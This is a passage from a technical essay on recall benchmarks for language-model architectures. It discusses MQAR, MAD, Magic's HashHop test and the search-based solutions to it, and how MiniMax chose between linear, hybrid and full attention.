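If missing recall causes the gap, adding attention only where recall is needed should close it. Arora and colleagues tested this by adding attention in three layers of a plain gated convolution model with about 350 million parameters.

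| Tokens that get attention in the three layers | Perplexity, recall tokens | Perplexity, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.98 | 11.01 |
| Random tokens | 6.17 | 12.94 |
| Tokens that occurred earlier in the text | 2.35 | 9.54 |
| All tokens | 1.95 | 8.59 |
| Transformer, for comparison | 1.98 | 9.44 |

Placing attention at random, the control, did not help. Attention on repeated tokens brought the model almost level with the transformer, and three layers of full attention put it ahead. This experiment is better evidence than the 82% figure because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect on real text.

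The group used the selection rule in the third row, which compares tokens exactly, to test the explanation. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) presents the group's next architecture, Based, which keeps the principle in a simpler form. It combines linear attention over the whole text with sliding-window attention for exact lookup of the most recent tokens. To bring linear attention closer to ordinary attention, Based replaces the exponential in the attention weights with 1 + *x* + *x*²/2, the first terms of its Taylor series. This polynomial lets the layer keep running sums instead of the tokens themselves. A designer can improve recall by enlarging the table of sums or the window, but the model then uses more memory and runs more slowly.

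MQAR soon became a standard test for new recurrent layers. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) reports MQAR results for DeltaNet, whose update rule can overwrite an old value stored under a key. *Rodimus* (2024) leaves transformers out of its MQAR comparison because they tend to score perfectly. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) uses the Zoology code to test five recurrent architectures and modified versions of each. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) combines MQAR with three other tasks, including one that requires repeating a string backwards.

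A program generates new test strings, so overfitting to the benchmark is a more realistic worry here than contamination. *MDN* (2026), for example, describes a competing layer called KDA as specifically optimised for associative recall. A high MQAR score from such a layer shows that the optimisation worked, but not necessarily that it made a better language model.

### Predicting large models from small ones

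Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, tried to answer that question with a suite of six tasks called MAD. The tasks are plain recall, recall with noise, recall with keys and values of several tokens, selective copying, compressing a string into a single token, and memorising a fixed list of facts. The team tested 21 small architectures, gave every fixed-state model a memory of 4,096 numbers, and tried six combinations of training settings for each task setting.

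It then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to find the lowest perplexity that each architecture reaches with a given amount of computation. Average MAD scores correlated linearly with this perplexity at every computing budget. The paper's text gives no coefficient, and the correlation rests on far fewer than 500 comparisons, because the main analysis covers only the original Hyena and four successive improvements to it, such as adding attention layers, and a second analysis compares Mamba with and without attention layers. Poli and colleagues found that the relationship was noisier across families of architectures. Their evidence therefore supports using MAD to decide whether a change improves a given design, but gives much less support for using it to choose between families such as Mamba and Hyena.

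Hybrids did well in both the small and large experiments. Architectures that alternated attention with another kind of layer scored an average of 8.1 points higher on MAD, and among the language models the best share of attention layers was 25%. But the ranking changed when the team trained models to read raw bytes instead of tokens, so a single MAD score per architecture cannot predict both rankings. On bytes, the transformer fell behind even the designs without attention.

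MAD and MQAR sometimes give different results on recall. In the MAD results listed in the DeltaNet paper, a multi-head Hyena variant scores 99.0% on plain recall and the transformer 94.1%, whereas transformers solve MQAR perfectly. MAD's recall task uses at most 128 different tokens, and some settings provide only 800 training examples, so it may partly measure how fast a model learns from little data, as Long Range Arena did.

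*A Predictive Mechanistic Benchmark for Language Modeling in Transformers and State-Space Models* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, is a further attempt to build a predictive suite. It presents 28 tasks that together take less than an hour on one graphics processor, and reports that their rankings correlate with language-modelling loss. It also proposes Hydra, a layer that runs attention and two kinds of state-space model side by side. Hydra matched or beat transformers and conventional hybrids at 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

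### How the learning rate can decide the result

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 for each architecture on MQAR and reported the best result. *Rodimus*, which follows the MQAR settings, lists four rates over the same range, spaced by a factor of four or five. This spacing is fine enough if a model trains well over a broad range of rates.

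In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) showed that recurrent models are often sensitive to the learning rate. In more than 3,000 training runs on MQAR and a copying task, transformers did well over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates and almost perfectly in a narrow window. The coarser grid used in earlier work could miss this window entirely. With a finer grid, Mamba solved MQAR on strings much longer than its width, which earlier results had suggested it could not do. Hyena also improved but still trailed at small widths, so tuning did not fully explain its weakness.

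The shape of the model also mattered. In the copying task, Okpekpe and Orvieto compared these versions:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

A team would conclude that Mamba can't copy if it matched the parameter counts by adding layers, but would find no difference from the transformer if it added width instead. On MQAR, the number of layers can even reverse which architecture scores higher. With a single layer, attention scored 2% and Mamba 99%, though attention also reached 99% with a short convolution in front of it.

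These results leave the main finding of *Zoology* intact, because its analysis of real text does not depend on the settings for the puzzle and Mamba was not among its models. But they undermine the practice of treating failure on MQAR as proof that an architecture cannot store enough information. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that Mamba's built-in forgetting weakens the training signal from distant tokens, because DeltaNet, which lacks this decay, trained almost as reliably as a transformer. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), layers without decay similarly did best on the harder settings, while gated layers learned more slowly but gradually caught up. The gap between them therefore depends on when the experimenter stops training.

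Several 2026 papers take more care over this. *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* (2026) used learning rates spaced by a factor of about two and repeated each configuration with eight random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) used five seeds to choose a learning rate for each architecture, then trained the final models with ten new ones, so lucky runs that influenced the choice did not count towards the result. Its new layer beat Mamba-2 by 25.6 points.

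*Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) shows how much luck can affect recall scores. At a poorly calibrated learning rate, one variant averaged 25.1% on a recall puzzle, but a single run reached 74.4%. Reporting only the best run would have made the variant look much better than its average.

### What a toy score is good for

*HELMET* (2024), a study of 59 language models built for long texts, raises a more general objection. It found that synthetic tasks poorly predict performance in realistic applications, and that models' relative strengths differ from one kind of application to another. A model's score at finding a sentence planted in a long text is therefore a poor basis for choosing it to summarise legal files.

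Architecture designers can reply that they use toy tasks to find out whether a layer lacks a particular mechanism. They train small models from scratch on MQAR for this purpose, whereas *HELMET* compares finished models, which differ in data, size and training as well as architecture. On this view, a low score is a reason to look for a fault, and a high score means only that this fault is absent. The history of H3, Mamba and Based fits this reply well. In each case, a failure on a toy task, or on the recall tokens in real text, led to a specific change that then helped with language modeling.

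The reply holds for that use, but researchers also draw broader conclusions from the scores. *MDN* cites *Zoology* when it calls MQAR highly predictive of language-modelling performance, but *Zoology* claimed only that MQAR correlates with recall in real text. The two claims differ because a layer can improve at recall and get worse at something else that matters for perplexity.

The easy versions of the puzzle are also becoming less useful. In *Voltic* (2026), seven models scored above 99.8% on a standard form of MQAR, so it could not separate them. The researchers built harder forms in which a key's value sometimes changes partway through the string, or in which a quarter of the displayed values are wrong. The Voltic layer, which they had designed to tell real changes from noise, did best on these. This confirms that the mechanism works as intended, but it is weak evidence for comparing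 architectures, because the same team chose which ability to test and designed the layer to have it.

One remedy is to follow the puzzle with a measurement on ordinary text. *Memory by Design* (2026) first runs MQAR, then applies the *Zoology* method to Wikipedia articles, scoring predictions that complete a rare pair of tokens seen within the previous 1,024 tokens. Its new layers improved on the recurrent designs they were based on, but attention remained the best at recall. *Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) uses an induction-head puzzle only to work out in theory what its method can and cannot retrieve. It measures the method's performance on tasks such as answering questions about documents and calling software tools.

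## HashHop: a lab releases the test it used to design its architecture

In August 2024 Magic, a San Francisco startup with 23 employees, announced LTM-2-mini (LTM stands for long-term memory), a language model that could take in 100 million tokens at once, roughly 10 million lines of code or 750 novels. Magic wanted to build a programming assistant that has a company's whole codebase and documentation in context. The announcement, *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), also reported $320 million of new investment and introduced HashHop, the recall test behind its main results. Magic had trained small models on similar puzzles while working on the architecture, so it designed, trained and advertised its model with the same kind of task.

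### Why Magic wanted a new test

The popular long-context test at the time was the needle in a haystack, in which a tester inserts an odd fact into a long document and asks the model to find it. Magic's example is a sentence about Arun and Max having coffee at Blue Bottle, placed in a novel about whales. The sentence is so out of place that a model can learn to notice it, keep it and forget the rest of the novel. This takes much less memory than a real task, where anything in the text may matter. Magic also objected that the test favors retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program picks out a few relevant passages and the language model reads only those. Such a system can score well without a long context.

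Magic considered the induction-head tests for H3 and Mamba easier still, because the special marker identifies the token to remember as the model reads it. In Mamba's version, the model has to remember one token from a vocabulary of 16, or 4 bits, compared with 328 bits for the 41-character coffee sentence at one byte per character. The objection matters less for H3, whose designers used the test only to look for a missing mechanism.

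### A chain of random strings

A HashHop prompt consists entirely of pairs of random strings, which Magic calls hashes. Here is a very small one with four-letter hashes:

```
LxPa → dVhN
gYcS → uJfE
qTzB → mRwK
mRwK → LxPa
```

Starting from qTzB, one hop leads to mRwK, a second to LxPa and a third to dVhN. The generator shuffles the pairs, so here the last link of the chain comes first, before a model can tell that it will matter. The pair starting with gYcS isn't needed for this question, but the next question might start there. No pair stands out, and random letters can't be compressed.

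Magic credited the idea of chains to RULER, an earlier collection of synthetic long-context tests. Magic compared the hops to variable assignments and library imports in a codebase, where a programmer often has to follow several references to find out what a name means.

HashHop has two versions. In the easier one, the model writes out every hash along the way (mRwK, LxPa, dVhN). Each step is then a single lookup, because the model can use the hash it has just written to find the next one. In the harder version, the model writes only dVhN, so it has to do the successive lookups inside the network before producing any output, for example by finding mRwK in one layer and using it as the query in a later one.

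Magic's code makes it possible to estimate how much a model must remember. The example in the documentation asks for a prompt of one million tokens, counts three characters per token, and uses hashes of 16 characters. If each line holds two hashes, an equals sign with a space on either side, and a line break, it takes up 36 characters, and the prompt contains

3,000,000 / 36 ≈ 83,333 pairs.

The sample hashes consist of upper- and lower-case letters, so each character carries log₂ 52 ≈ 5.7 bits and each hash about 91.2 bits. To answer a one-hop question about any pair, the model must have kept at least the second hash of every pair:

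83,333 × 91.2 ≈ 7.6 million bits, or about 0.95 megabytes.

This is nearly two million times the 4 bits in Mamba's test, but it is still little data. The 32-layer transformer's key-value cache takes up 131 gigabytes at a million tokens, well over 100,000 times as much. A fixed-state model of the same dimensions, with 8 tables of 128 × 128 two-byte numbers in each layer, has 8.4 megabytes of memory. By bit count alone, it could score perfectly on prompts of up to about 9 million tokens. In practice it would probably fail much earlier, because the stored pairs interfere with one another. At 100 million tokens the minimum is 95 megabytes, which is more than such a model has but only about a thousandth of the memory on one large graphics processor.

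### Magic's results

Magic tested LTM-2-mini at ten lengths from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, after training it on hashes.

| Version | Up to 32 million tokens | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 hops, all steps written out | 100% | 95% | 85% to 95% |
| 2 hops, final hash only | 100% | 95% | 80% |

Performance got worse with three or more hops and no written steps. Magic gave no figures for these cases and attributed the decline to the settings chosen for this particular model.

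The announcement does not state how many questions each score is based on. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 questions per score. In that case, the 95% and 85% scores at 100 million tokens differ by two answers, which is too small a difference to interpret. The decline in scores with length is better supported. Pooling the six hop counts would give 120 questions at each length, with no errors at 32 million tokens, 6 at 50 million and 12 at 100 million.

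Magic also compared the cost of its method with that of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta that uses full attention. Llama has 126 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, and each number takes up 2 bytes. The cache for one token is therefore

126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 516,096 bytes,

where the last factor of 2 covers keys and values. For 100 million tokens this comes to about 51.6 terabytes. Magic rounded down to 51 and divided by the 80 gigabytes on an H100, a graphics processor from Nvidia, to get 638 H100s for a single user. Without the rounding it would be 645. LTM-2-mini, according to Magic, needs a small fraction of one H100 for the same context, and its method of handling the context takes about a thousandth of the computation per generated token.

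The arithmetic for Llama is sound, but the comparison favors Magic, because nobody would choose full attention in all 126 layers for a context of this length. If only a quarter of the layers used it, the cache would need about 160 H100s. Llama is also a very large model, and Magic did not give the size of LTM-2-mini. Size probably doesn't explain most of the thousandfold saving, because Magic expected its largest LTM-2 model to use only twice the resources per token of context that the mini version does. But readers can't check this, since Magic did not describe the mechanism.

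### One program for training and test items

Magic released the code for *HashHop* (2024) under the permissive MIT licence. Its main function generates one test item and returns the shuffled pairs, along with the correct answers in two forms. According to the documentation, the plain-text form, called the completion, is for training, and the structured list of targets is for evaluation.

The release therefore provides unlimited practice items, though knowing their answers doesn't help on a later test. *Planning vs Reasoning* (2024), which used HashHop to study LoRA layers (small trainable additions to a finished model), concluded that overfitting to a test generated this way is impossible.

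That conclusion holds for memorising items but not for specialising in the task. A model trained on hashes can learn that every prompt is a list of pairs, that all hashes have the same length, and that only exact matches count. A team that picks its layers by their HashHop scores builds the same assumptions into the architecture. The team will prefer a layer that finds identical strings to one that connects a function with a comment describing it in other words. Testing on new HashHop items won't reveal the mistake.

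Training on the test format is reasonable when the goal is to test what an architecture can learn, as it is with MQAR. Magic disclosed that it had trained the model on hashes. The model's scores are evidence that the LTM architecture can learn exact lookup over tens of millions of tokens, but only weak evidence that a model trained on code would make good use of that much code.

Magic gave two demonstrations of practical use, both by a prototype trained on code changes. The prototype wrote a calculator using a custom interface framework it had seen only in its context, and it added a password strength meter to Documenso, an open-source application. Magic admitted that this model, several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones, was not yet good enough at writing code. Magic reported no scores or context lengths for the demonstrations, so they don't show how the HashHop results relate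 to programming.

The HashHop scores would have been more informative if Magic had tested the model on problems that differed from its training. For example, it could have trained on chains of up to three hops and tested on six, or changed the length of the hashes. The announcement doesn't state which hash lengths and hop counts the training covered, so readers can't tell whether any of the results required the model to go beyond its training data.

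Outsiders have compared designs by training each one on data from the generator. In *RecurFormer*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took trained transformers and used Mamba blocks to replace the attention heads that mostly attend to nearby tokens. (Heads are the parallel units inside an attention layer, each with its own queries.) They then trained the modified models further on HashHop, with 8-character hashes, chains of 16 links and prompts of 6,144 characters. Their score is the fraction of the chain that the model gets right before its first mistake.

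Replacing 90% of Llama2-7B's heads shrank its cache by about 90% and lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.839. PyramidInfer, a competing method that saves memory by discarding tokens that receive little attention, scored 0.462 with a cache about as small. HashHop is especially difficult for such a method because any discarded pair might be the one needed to answer the question, whereas a model can safely drop much of an ordinary text.

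When Yan and colleagues replaced all the heads, the score fell to zero for every model they tried. The smallest, Qwen2-0.5B, still scored 0.815 with half its heads replaced but only 0.051 with three quarters replaced. A designer can learn from this that some attention is indispensable, and roughly how much. But the score doesn't measure everything the model loses. On Wikipedia text, Qwen2-0.5B with half its heads replaced had a perplexity of 14.2 after further training, considerably worse than the original's 12.1. The prompts are also only about 2,000 tokens long, so they test whether a mechanism is present but not whether it works over long distances.

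A model that handles very long contexts on one recall task may not do so on another. *Hardware-aligned Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-term Memory Access* (2025) tested RAMba, a model that attends only to selected chunks of the text, on finding a passkey hidden in a long document. The passkey was made of random tokens instead of the usual digits, which made the task harder. RAMba found it every time at 64 million tokens, although it was fine-tuned on contexts of only 4,000 tokens. On harder retrieval tasks, its performance dropped significantly beyond one million tokens. A claim about context length should therefore name the task, and Magic's "100 million tokens" means 100 million tokens of hash pairs.

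### Zyphra's search system

Zyphra, an AI company in Palo Alto, solved HashHop without a long-context model. *Reaching 1B context length with RAG* (Alonso and Millidge) describes a search system that runs on an ordinary processor and passes a few thousand tokens to GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

The system splits the prompt into chunks and records which strings each one contains. It then links chunks that share a hash to form a graph. In the small example above, qTzB → mRwK is linked to mRwK → LxPa, which is linked to LxPa → dVhN, while gYcS → uJfE has no links. To search the graph, the system uses a relative of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. It works like a random walk that starts from the chunk matching the question, follows links, and regularly jumps back to the start. The more often the walk visits a chunk, the higher that chunk ranks, and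 chunks it can't reach get a score of zero. The system retrieves 65 items, and GPT-4o mini, after seeing a few worked examples, writes out the chain.

Ordinary search finds only text that resembles the question, so it returns the first pair and misses the rest. Alonso and Millidge confirmed that a version without the graph failed at more than one hop. The graph version came very close to Magic's published scores up to 16 million tokens and exceeded them at 50 and 100 million. It remained almost perfect at one billion tokens, ten times Magic's longest prompt.

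They asked 100 questions at the shorter lengths but only 15 to 40 at lengths from 100 million to one billion tokens. Suppose the system got every one of them right. If its true accuracy is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is *pⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest accuracy that a perfect result leaves reasonably plausible:

| Questions, all correct | Lowest plausible accuracy |
|---|---|
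| 15 | 82% |
| 40 | 93% |
| 100 | 97% |

Zyphra's lead over Magic at 100 million tokens is also uncertain, because the difference could be due to chance. If Magic's 90% means 18 correct answers out of 20, and Zyphra's system answered every question correctly, the two systems made two errors in total. If they were equally accurate, both errors would fall among Magic's 20 answers 32% of the time if Zyphra's system answered 15 questions, and 11% of the time if it answered 40.

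But the system's design supports the claim better than the sample does. Exact matching of random 16-letter strings stays reliable as the text grows, because accidental matches remain practically impossible. GPT-4o mini receives about the same amount of text whether the prompt has one million tokens or one billion, so accuracy is unlikely to fall much with length.

### Sharma's 300 lines

In January 2026 the developer Asankhaya Sharma published a simpler solution in *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery*. Sharma started with how tokenizers split hashes into tokens, the units of text that language models process. A tokenizer has no single token for a random string, so it breaks the string into pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer turns one 16-letter hash into seven tokens, so a model has to match one sequence of seven tokens to another. If each hash were a single token, the task would be a plain key-value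 lookup, much like MQAR.

The solver consists of about 300 lines of Python. It gives each distinct hash its own number and each number a random vector of 128 values, scaled to length one. To answer a question, it compares the vector for the queried hash with the vectors for all keys in the prompt, using the same dot product as attention. A hash compared with itself gives exactly 1. Two different hashes typically give a value within about 0.09 of zero, and even among the roughly 830,000 keys in a prompt of ten million tokens, the largest value for a wrong key would be a little over 0.4. The solver divides these values by 0.001 before converting them into weights, which gives practically all the weight to the correct key. It can repeat the lookup for further hops.

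Sharma reported a score of 100% at every length from 1,000 to 10 million tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 100% at 1,000 tokens, 96% at 10,000, 77% at 100,000 and 4% at one million. The Gemini figures suggest HashHop detects a real weakness in ordinary long-context models, but they don't allow a fair comparison with LTM-2-mini because it was trained on hashes.

The solver learns nothing, and the attention calculation is hardly necessary, because giving identical hashes the same number already solves the recognition problem. A Python dictionary, which looks up a value by its key, would return the same answers. When a reader commented that a text search such as grep would work as well, Sharma largely agreed and said the project began as an attempt to see whether attention could act as a simple hash table.

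Sharma also applied the idea to a more useful task, code search, using a 165-million-parameter model that treats each function name as one token. With 2,000 functions, the model found the right one every time. With 20,000, it found the right one for 67% of queries that described the function and 70% of queries that gave its exact name, for which a plain text search would have worked. The idea therefore did worse on a moderately large code collection than on ten million tokens of hashes, where it was perfect.

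### Fair solutions or exploits?

Whether these solutions are exploits depends on which ability HashHop is supposed to test. If it is the ability to answer questions about a very long list of pairs, both solutions have it. Magic's code generates prompts and answers but does not limit memory, forbid an outside index, or require a neural network to do the work. A customer who needed this task done would be right to choose the cheapest program that answers correctly.

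Zyphra also points out that it used an off-the-shelf language model with no training on hashes, whereas LTM-2-mini was trained on them. By that measure, Zyphra's entry is the less specialised of the two. Its graph search could in principle work on any documents that share names or terms, but Alonso and Millidge left that to future work and reported results only on HashHop.

If HashHop is meant to test how much a neural network can hold in its own working memory, both solutions avoid the difficulty by keeping the complete text, or an index of it, in ordinary computer memory. This takes about 300 megabytes for 100 million tokens at three characters per token, which fits in any laptop's memory. The task given to Sharma's program also omits the hardest part for a language model, which is assembling a hash from several tokens. The program can only answer questions about pairs.

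The second reading fits Magic's purpose better. Magic complained about small state vectors, wanted to know what a model can store and retrieve, and used the test to choose between architectures. For that use, the two solutions are exploits and don't refute Magic's results. An architecture team can still learn something by training two neural networks on HashHop with the same memory budget and comparing their results.

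They weaken HashHop more as a public benchmark. Magic took RAG's apparent success on the needle test as a sign that the test was flawed, and designed HashHop without the semantic hints that made that success possible. Requiring several hops also defeats the simplest kind of search. But the random strings that stop a model from guessing what matters also make exact search infallible, because each one is unique and has no synonyms or spelling variants. In real code, by contrast, hundreds of variables may share the name "data", and a question may describe a function without naming it.

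So a HashHop score means little unless the reader knows what kind of system produced it. Magic could have helped by publishing a rule, for instance that a system may read the prompt only once and must report how many bytes it has stored before it sees the question. If the rule also limited storage to near the 95-megabyte minimum for 100 million tokens, even a search index would have to be very compact. Magic could also have included questions that exact matching can't answer, though these would have brought back some of the meaning it had worked to remove.

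Nobody outside Magic could apply such a rule to LTM-2-mini. Magic released the test but not the model's weights or a description of its architecture, and it offered no API access. Alonso and Millidge had to use the scores in the announcement, and Sharma could only guess at the mechanism. The model might contain something close to a learned hash table. That would do very well on HashHop and could also be useful for code, but it would be a much narrower achievement than a 100-million-token working memory.

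### What Magic has released since

Magic published its next detailed research update, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), two years later, in September. It described a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, using about a fiftieth of the training computation. Magic called its long-context work quite mature but gave no HashHop scores or other long-context results, and said it still looked forward to releasing the model. By then other companies were selling long-context models. In December 2026 Subquadratic launched one with a four-million-token window, and reported a score of 92.6% on RULER at that length in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Customers can use that model, so outsiders can at least run their own tests on it.

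According to the update, after the hash experiments, Magic trained a small model in late 2024 with an architecture for very long contexts, but its first attempts to scale up pretraining repeatedly failed. The remedies Magic lists include stable low-precision arithmetic, correct rules for adjusting training settings to model size, and bug fixes. Testing small models on a recall puzzle does not reveal such problems in advance.

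Magic now relies much less on very small models. It found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. It learned this from contests in training a small language model quickly, not from HashHop. For each proposed change, it trains three models, the largest using 100 times as much computation as the smallest. It then fits a curve to the results and keeps the change if the curve predicts a gain at full scale.

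Magic has also replaced the random strings in its tests with real text that it keeps out of training, and it measures how well a model predicts that text. The material consists of its own codebase, private code acquired from other startups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic removes any document that shares a 96-character passage with the training data or resembles that data too closely. For its tests of factual knowledge, it has another company's model reword the source documents, and it uses each set only once per model generation so that it can't tune to them.

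These precautions deal with contamination and with repeated selection on the same items, and ordinary code tests a coding model better than hashes do. But the private code can't serve as a public benchmark. Magic asked Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, to verify the competing models' figures. Nobody outside Magic can repeat the measurement on its own model, because Magic has released neither the weights nor the private test files.

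## MiniMax: benchmark scores and the choice of attention, 2025 to 2026

The Chinese company MiniMax has changed the type of attention in its main language models twice since January 2025 and has published much of the evidence behind its decisions. MiniMax-Text-01 used linear attention in most of its layers. M2, released in October 2025, went back to full attention in every layer. M3, from mid-2026, uses sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected parts of the earlier text. Each time, MiniMax had to judge from benchmark scores, often those of smaller models, whether a design that needs less compute would make a large model less capable.

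### Seven linear layers for every full one

MiniMax wanted a model that could read more than a million tokens on one machine with 640 gigabytes of graphics memory (*MiniMax-01*, 2025). MiniMax-Text-01 has 456 billion parameters, which take up 456 gigabytes at one byte each and leave 184 gigabytes for everything else. Its 80 layers repeat a pattern of seven linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer, so ten layers use full attention. Each of those ten stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made of 128 two-byte numbers. The key-value cache for a million tokens therefore needs 41 gigabytes, which fits in the remaining memory. If all 80 layers used full attention, the cache would need about 328 gigabytes.

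The linear layers use lightning attention, which members of the team had developed earlier as a fast way to compute linear attention. Each layer compares tokens with each other directly within a short block of text and uses the running table of sums for everything before the block.

The team first trained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models with only lightning attention did about as well as those with full attention on most tests but failed the needle-in-a-haystack retrieval test, so the team ruled them out. A hybrid of lightning and full attention matched or beat full attention on that test. At 3 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 98.0 on it, while hybrids with sliding-window layers in place of the lightning layers scored between 40.9 and 57.9. All of these hybrids averaged between 53.4 and 55.2 on commonsense tests.

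MiniMax then compared two 28-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, and the other replaced it with lightning attention in seven of every eight layers.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 28.2 | 32.2 |
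| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 65.6 | 67.5 |

The hybrid scored higher on six of the eight tests and was 1.2 points ahead on average. These results and the needle test made it a reasonable choice. But most of these tests use short prompts, and the models were too weak for some of them. Models that solve fewer than one in 20 MATH problems rarely complete a long chain of reasoning with either design, so comparing them gives little information about what full attention contributes to such reasoning.

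The paper's own scaling curves also gave a reason for caution. They predict the training loss *L* from the amount of computation *C*:

full attention: *L* = 3.7087 *C*^−0.0798

hybrid: *L* = 3.4797 *C*^−0.0763

At *C* = 1 the hybrid's predicted loss is 6.2% lower. At *C* = 10,000 it is only 3.1% lower, because the curve for full attention falls slightly faster. The difference in exponents is small and could come from fitting error. Still, the curves don't support assuming that the hybrid's lead would persist at every size.

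MiniMax attributed the hybrid's strong retrieval to linear layers having more memory capacity than full-attention layers. It reached this conclusion by rewriting full attention as a recurrent calculation and counting only the running output as memory. But that calculation restarts for every token and rereads all the stored keys and values, so its real memory is the cache. In MiniMax-Text-01, a linear layer stores 64 × 128 × 128 numbers, about a million. A full-attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, so it holds more than a linear layer after 512 tokens.

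### The multi-hop deficit and the proxy metric

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the choice of attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* MiniMax (2025) published the same account on Hugging Face on 30 October, shortly after M2's release. Sun wrote that when the company developed MiniMax-Text-01, everyone was evaluating models on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. MiniMax's small hybrids looked as good as full-attention models on these benchmarks. (For its architecture experiments, *MiniMax-01* reports results on SCROLLS, a similar collection, instead of LongBench.) At a larger scale, Sun wrote, the hybrid had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning.

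Multi-hop reasoning means combining facts from several places, where each fact determines what to look for next. A contract might state that late payments follow the rules of the customer's regional office, an appendix might name the office, and a third document might contain its rules. The needle test needs only one lookup. MiniMax has not explained the deficit, but the number of full-attention layers may matter. Unless the model writes out its intermediate results, as in the easier version of HashHop, each exact lookup has to happen in a later layer than the previous lookup. Only ten of MiniMax-Text-01's 80 layers have full attention and can do exact lookup over the whole text.

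The team built proxy metrics for this weakness and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun then asked whether the metrics still predicted performance at an even larger scale, and whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses. The answer was "Who knows", because MiniMax had not run experiments to test either.

The doubt is justified even if the proxy was good when the team built it. Suppose that ordinary models that do well on short two-step puzzles also do well on long investigations, because both depend on general skill at looking things up. A team that then tunes a hybrid on the puzzles may find a layer arrangement that handles exactly two steps, which raises the puzzle score but may not improve the model on investigations that need six steps. Sun invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.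 Here the problem affected even a private metric that nobody outside the company could have trained on.

MiniMax could have tested the proxy by training large models with both designs, but it used the proxy to avoid that expense. Measuring the results can also be expensive. A lab needs about 2,200 independent tasks per model for the difference between solving 50% and 53% of them to equal two standard errors. Running that many is cheap for exam questions but very expensive for tasks that take an agent hours. Sun adds that the training data keeps changing, so an experiment run on last month's data might give the opposite result on today's.

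Sun gives no scores for the multi-hop deficit and does not describe the tasks in the proxy metrics. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the deficit was or whether another linear layer would have avoided it.

### Precision, caching and software

MiniMax also had engineering reasons for returning to full attention, including numerical precision. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model that kept lightning attention, reported serious precision problems during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding than full attention, probably because it keeps updating the same table, so errors can build up, whereas full attention stores each key and value once.

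Another was prefix caching, which saves a provider money when many requests begin with the same text, because the provider processes that text once and keeps the result. With full attention, the provider can cut the saved cache at any token and continue from there. A linear layer's table mixes everything up to one point, so the provider has to save a separate copy for each point from which a later request might continue. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that prefix caching is especially valuable for coding agents, because many runs reuse the same code and tool history.

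Speculative decoding, in which a component that needs little compute proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together, raised a similar problem. When some tokens are rejected, a full-attention model can delete their entries from the cache, but a linear layer has to return to an earlier version of its table. Many linear designs also spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating, so they use graphics processors inefficiently. According to Sun, linear attention should in theory need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but the software was not good enough to achieve this.

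Sun considered the software problems solvable and named evaluation as the biggest challenge. But the decision was not based on benchmarks alone. Even a hybrid known to match full attention would have been less attractive if it made the service slower or more expensive.

Full attention also used a lot of memory. M2 has 62 layers, all with full attention, and each layer has 8 sets of keys and values. If each key has 128 numbers, as in MiniMax-Text-01, M2's cache takes up about 254,000 bytes per token, compared with 41,000 for that earlier, larger model.

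### Testing a sliding window for M2

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives figures for another alternative to full attention, hybrids of full and sliding-window attention. MiniMax varied the share of full attention, the position encoding and how the two types were mixed, and trained the hybrids on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The figures don't measure the lightning hybrid's multi-hop deficit, which the paper describes only in words.

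After pretraining, the scores were as follows:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several needles, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several needles, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
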